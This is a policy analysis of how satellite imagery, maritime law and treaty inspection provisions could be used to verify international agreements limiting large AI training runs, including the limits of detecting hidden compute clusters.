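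In July, following an American request, the European Union's governments agreed to wait 24 hours before publishing even the free Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of parts of the Middle East, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026).

Short delays in releasing satellite images would hardly matter to someone looking for a data center, which takes many months to build, and they may be enough for military purposes. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay stops enemies from using the images to choose targets, and that the case for an indefinite hold was weak. Planet's long hold hid nearly four months of activity. xAI added more than 20 turbines at Southaven in about half that time, and a training run could start and finish during a hold that long.

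Other suppliers filled some of the gap left by American companies that withheld images. According to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026), The Washington Post used 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media to document damage at 15 US military sites, and checked 109 of the images against Sentinel-2. Asia Times reported that MizarVision, a Chinese company, published labelled images of American forces that it had bought from other firms. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, told The New York Times that China could easily supply images of the areas American companies were withholding.

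The United States cannot hide a place from every buyer of satellite images. It came closer in 2001, when it bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of Afghanistan. But an institute checking an American accusation against China might find that the only sharp images came from American or Chinese companies. Sentinel-2 images could be used to confirm little more than that the buildings existed.

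Owning a satellite gives a state more independence. Kelevitch notes that Turkey's Göktürk-1 has a resolution of 0.7 metres and passes over Turkey about every two days. Its images are sharp enough to examine a suspected site's halls and tanks but too coarse to identify much of its cooling equipment, and one satellite could not search a large country.

### Rules against concealment

Arms-control treaties refer to a state's own satellites and other remote sensors as "national technical means". The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each side to use these sensors to check that the other was complying. It barred both sides from interfering with the other's sensors, for example by blinding a satellite with a laser, and from impeding them by deliberate concealment. Several later treaties had similar rules, including New START, which expired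 in February 2026. The United States and China have never had a bilateral arms-control treaty with such rules.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) copies both promises into a draft AI treaty. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft leaves out the ABM Treaty's exception that the ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices.

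Without that exception, governments could argue over what counts as concealment. Seawater cooling hides a cluster's heat, but it is also cheap and efficient. Amazon's standard data centers have no visible fans, presumably for reasons unrelated to satellites. A treaty could avoid some of these arguments by requiring states to declare every large generator and cooling outlet, so that an undeclared one would be a violation regardless of the owner's reasons.

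Treaties can also require a state to make its facilities easier to observe by satellite. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of certain missile shelters so that American satellites could photograph the inside. Under an AI treaty, monitors could similarly ask operators to shut down a site's generators for a few hours during satellite observation, though this would only confirm which equipment belonged to the site.

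Outside treaties, international law does little to stop one state from photographing another from orbit. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted 15 principles on remote sensing, which are not binding and do not require the photographed state's consent. Under these principles, the photographed state should have access to data about its territory on a non-discriminatory basis and at a reasonable cost. The principles cover only sensing for natural resources, land use and the environment, so they do not regulate spy satellites. Access to this data could help a state hide a cluster, since the state could buy images of the site and check what was visible.

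### Ships and platforms

Investigators have more legal freedom at sea. Within 12 nautical miles of a coast, foreign ships may pass through but may not gather intelligence, and foreign aircraft need permission. From 12 to 200 nautical miles, the coastal state has authority over fixed platforms and can bar ships from coming within 500 metres of them. Other states may still sail and fly nearby, although China and some others object to foreign military surveys in these waters. No state has territorial control over the high seas beyond.

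A rival's navy could gather close-range evidence that satellites cannot provide. It could fly a thermal drone from a passing ship, much as a reporter flew one from a garden at Southaven. It could also measure the warm-water plume directly and sample the exhaust.

Boarding a ship would be much harder. A ship on the high seas is under the authority of the state whose flag it flies, and a foreign warship may board it without that state's consent only in a few cases, such as suspected piracy. Government ships on non-commercial service are immune even in those cases. A rival state might therefore establish that a ship was generating a gigawatt but have no right to board it and inspect what was using the power.

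The draft treaty requires access from the nation "in which the site is present", but a ship on the high seas is not in any nation. The treaty would also have to require access from the flag state, and even then a state that wanted to cheat could register the ship in a country outside the treaty.

### What the AI proposals expect from satellites

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include satellite surveillance, but some rely on it much more than others.

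In one of the earlier studies, Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing first among ten ways to check compliance with an agreement. They call infrared images "particularly promising" because the heat from chips is hard to mask, but acknowledge that a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Their optimism about infrared seems misplaced, because very little of a cluster's heat has to leave as radiation that a thermal camera could detect.

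Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should track AI chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers. They think a state could probably hide 5,000-chip clusters, each using about 6 MW, and connect 20 of them for one large training run. The power supply would not necessarily reveal the clusters, because the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that can each generate tens of megawatts or more, and satellite analysts already expect to see naval reactors at a naval base.

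Baker and colleagues rely mainly on chip security features, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people who might reveal a violation. They treat satellite images as one of 15 supplements because a determined state could evade them. But evading satellites could make a violation easier to discover in other ways. To build underwater, for example, a state might have to hire one of the few companies with experience, whose staff could reveal the project. This is a good reason to include satellites in a treaty even if they would rarely detect a hidden site directly.

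The most specific draft, by Scher and colleagues, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The table combines their estimates of how quickly a cluster could reach 10²⁴ operations with their ratings of satellite and aerial surveillance for international checks.

| Cluster size, H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Usefulness of satellites and aircraft |
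|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful, but unreliable |
| 100 | 117 days | None listed |
| 16 | 2 years | None listed |

A cluster of a few hundred chips could break the treaty's main rule within weeks, and satellites would almost certainly miss it. Scher and colleagues accept that national technical means would not detect every dangerous violation, and their proposal also relies on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. They expect large sites to be found partly by their transmission lines, but this method would not work for a cluster with its own power plant.

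### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists would use the evidence to threaten a rival rather than enforce a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to physical attacks on data centers.

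The threat works only if rivals can find the project and tell how advanced it is. Teague and colleagues note that even without an international agreement, deterrence depends on locating a rival's computing power. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers this dependence a serious weakness. He argues that chips and data centers are poor indicators of progress, so a state might miss a breakthrough or attack because of one that had not happened.

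A gigawatt site looks much the same in satellite data whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Satellite evidence would therefore be more useful for choosing targets than for deciding whether an attack was justified. Spies and hackers inside an AI company could learn far more, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to use espionage.

The threat of attack also gives states a reason to bury or disperse their clusters, which would make them harder to find and destroy. Putting a cluster at sea might instead make it easier to attack. Teague and colleagues cite the 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines as evidence that a state can attack seabed infrastructure and leave investigators struggling to prove who did it.

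Scher and colleagues' draft includes a similar threat. If there is "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligent AI in violation of the agreement, members may take "protective actions", including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Images of turbines and warm buildings should not be enough to count as credible evidence.

### From an image to an inspection

Suppose the United States and China have adopted the draft treaty, and American analysts notice a new source of nitrogen dioxide in a remote Chinese desert. Sharper images show gas turbines and long halls, with no power line leading away. The table's times for the first two steps are rough estimates based on the methods described earlier, while the limits for replies and access come from the draft treaty.

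| Step | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged data reveal the nitrogen dioxide | About 4 months | Catalysts could keep emissions too low |
| Analysts obtain sharp photographs and thermal images | Days to weeks | Cloud, or resemblance to a bitcoin mine |
| China replies to a request for clarification | Up to 5 days | A plausible cover story |
| The treaty's council considers an inspection | No deadline | China could block it |
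| China admits the inspectors | 24 hours | Refusal |

China could say that the halls contain a bitcoin mine, which satellite images could not disprove. The United States could then ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The draft treaty requires the council to approve the inspection by consensus, and the council's first members are the United States and China, so China could veto it.

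The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, has a stronger rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. But no state is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

Satellite images can help justify an inspection but cannot force a government to accept it. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea after seeing American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A refusal is some evidence of a violation, but it is weaker evidence at a military site, where a state would have other reasons to keep foreigners out.

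American officials would also have to decide how much to reveal. They could find the site with a spy satellite and then publish a commercial photograph of it, which would protect the secret source. Evidence from a spy or a whistleblower would be harder to share. Under the draft treaty, such information would be kept confidential, but the treaty's technical body would also have to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. Read literally, that rule would require the body to give China an American tip about a Chinese site.

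A false accusation could make governments less willing to believe the next one. In 2009 a former IAEA official said that Syria was building a uranium-enrichment plant. Lewis's *Commercial Satellite Imagery* describes how independent analysts matched the building in a satellite image to photographs of a textile factory that East Germany had built. They could check the claim because they could buy an image of the site. Restrictions like those of 2026 might have prevented them from buying it.

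The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, unless the council agrees to change the limit. If a satellite search produced 100 false alarms in one country, as in the earlier example, clearing them by inspection alone would take five years.

Advance warning would also let the operator of a small site remove the evidence. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers in a 10,000-chip cluster weigh roughly 160 tonnes and would fit on about ten lorries. The servers for a gigawatt of H100s would weigh more than 11,000 tonnes. The draft lets officials watch the site and search vehicles during the final 24 hours, but a request for clarification could give the operator several days' notice before then. The United States could avoid giving this extra notice by asking for an inspection straight away, at the risk of making a more serious accusation with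 less evidence.

For a large cluster, the main problem is that inspectors would probably arrive too late. Meta's Llama 3 training run lasted at least 54 days, while the nitrogen dioxide search alone might take four months. At the rates in Scher and colleagues' table, a gigawatt of H100s could reach the draft's limit in about 24 minutes, and an inspection after that could only stop further training.

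Governments would have much more time if they acted during construction. Sentinel-2 could show newly cleared land a year or more before the chips were running. However, the draft allows challenge inspections only on credible information about dangerous AI activities, and an empty hall provides very little of that. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting an IAEA practice in which inspectors check a facility's design, including by visiting during construction. If a treaty required states to declare large data centers and their power plants before building them, an undeclared building site would be grounds for a visit.
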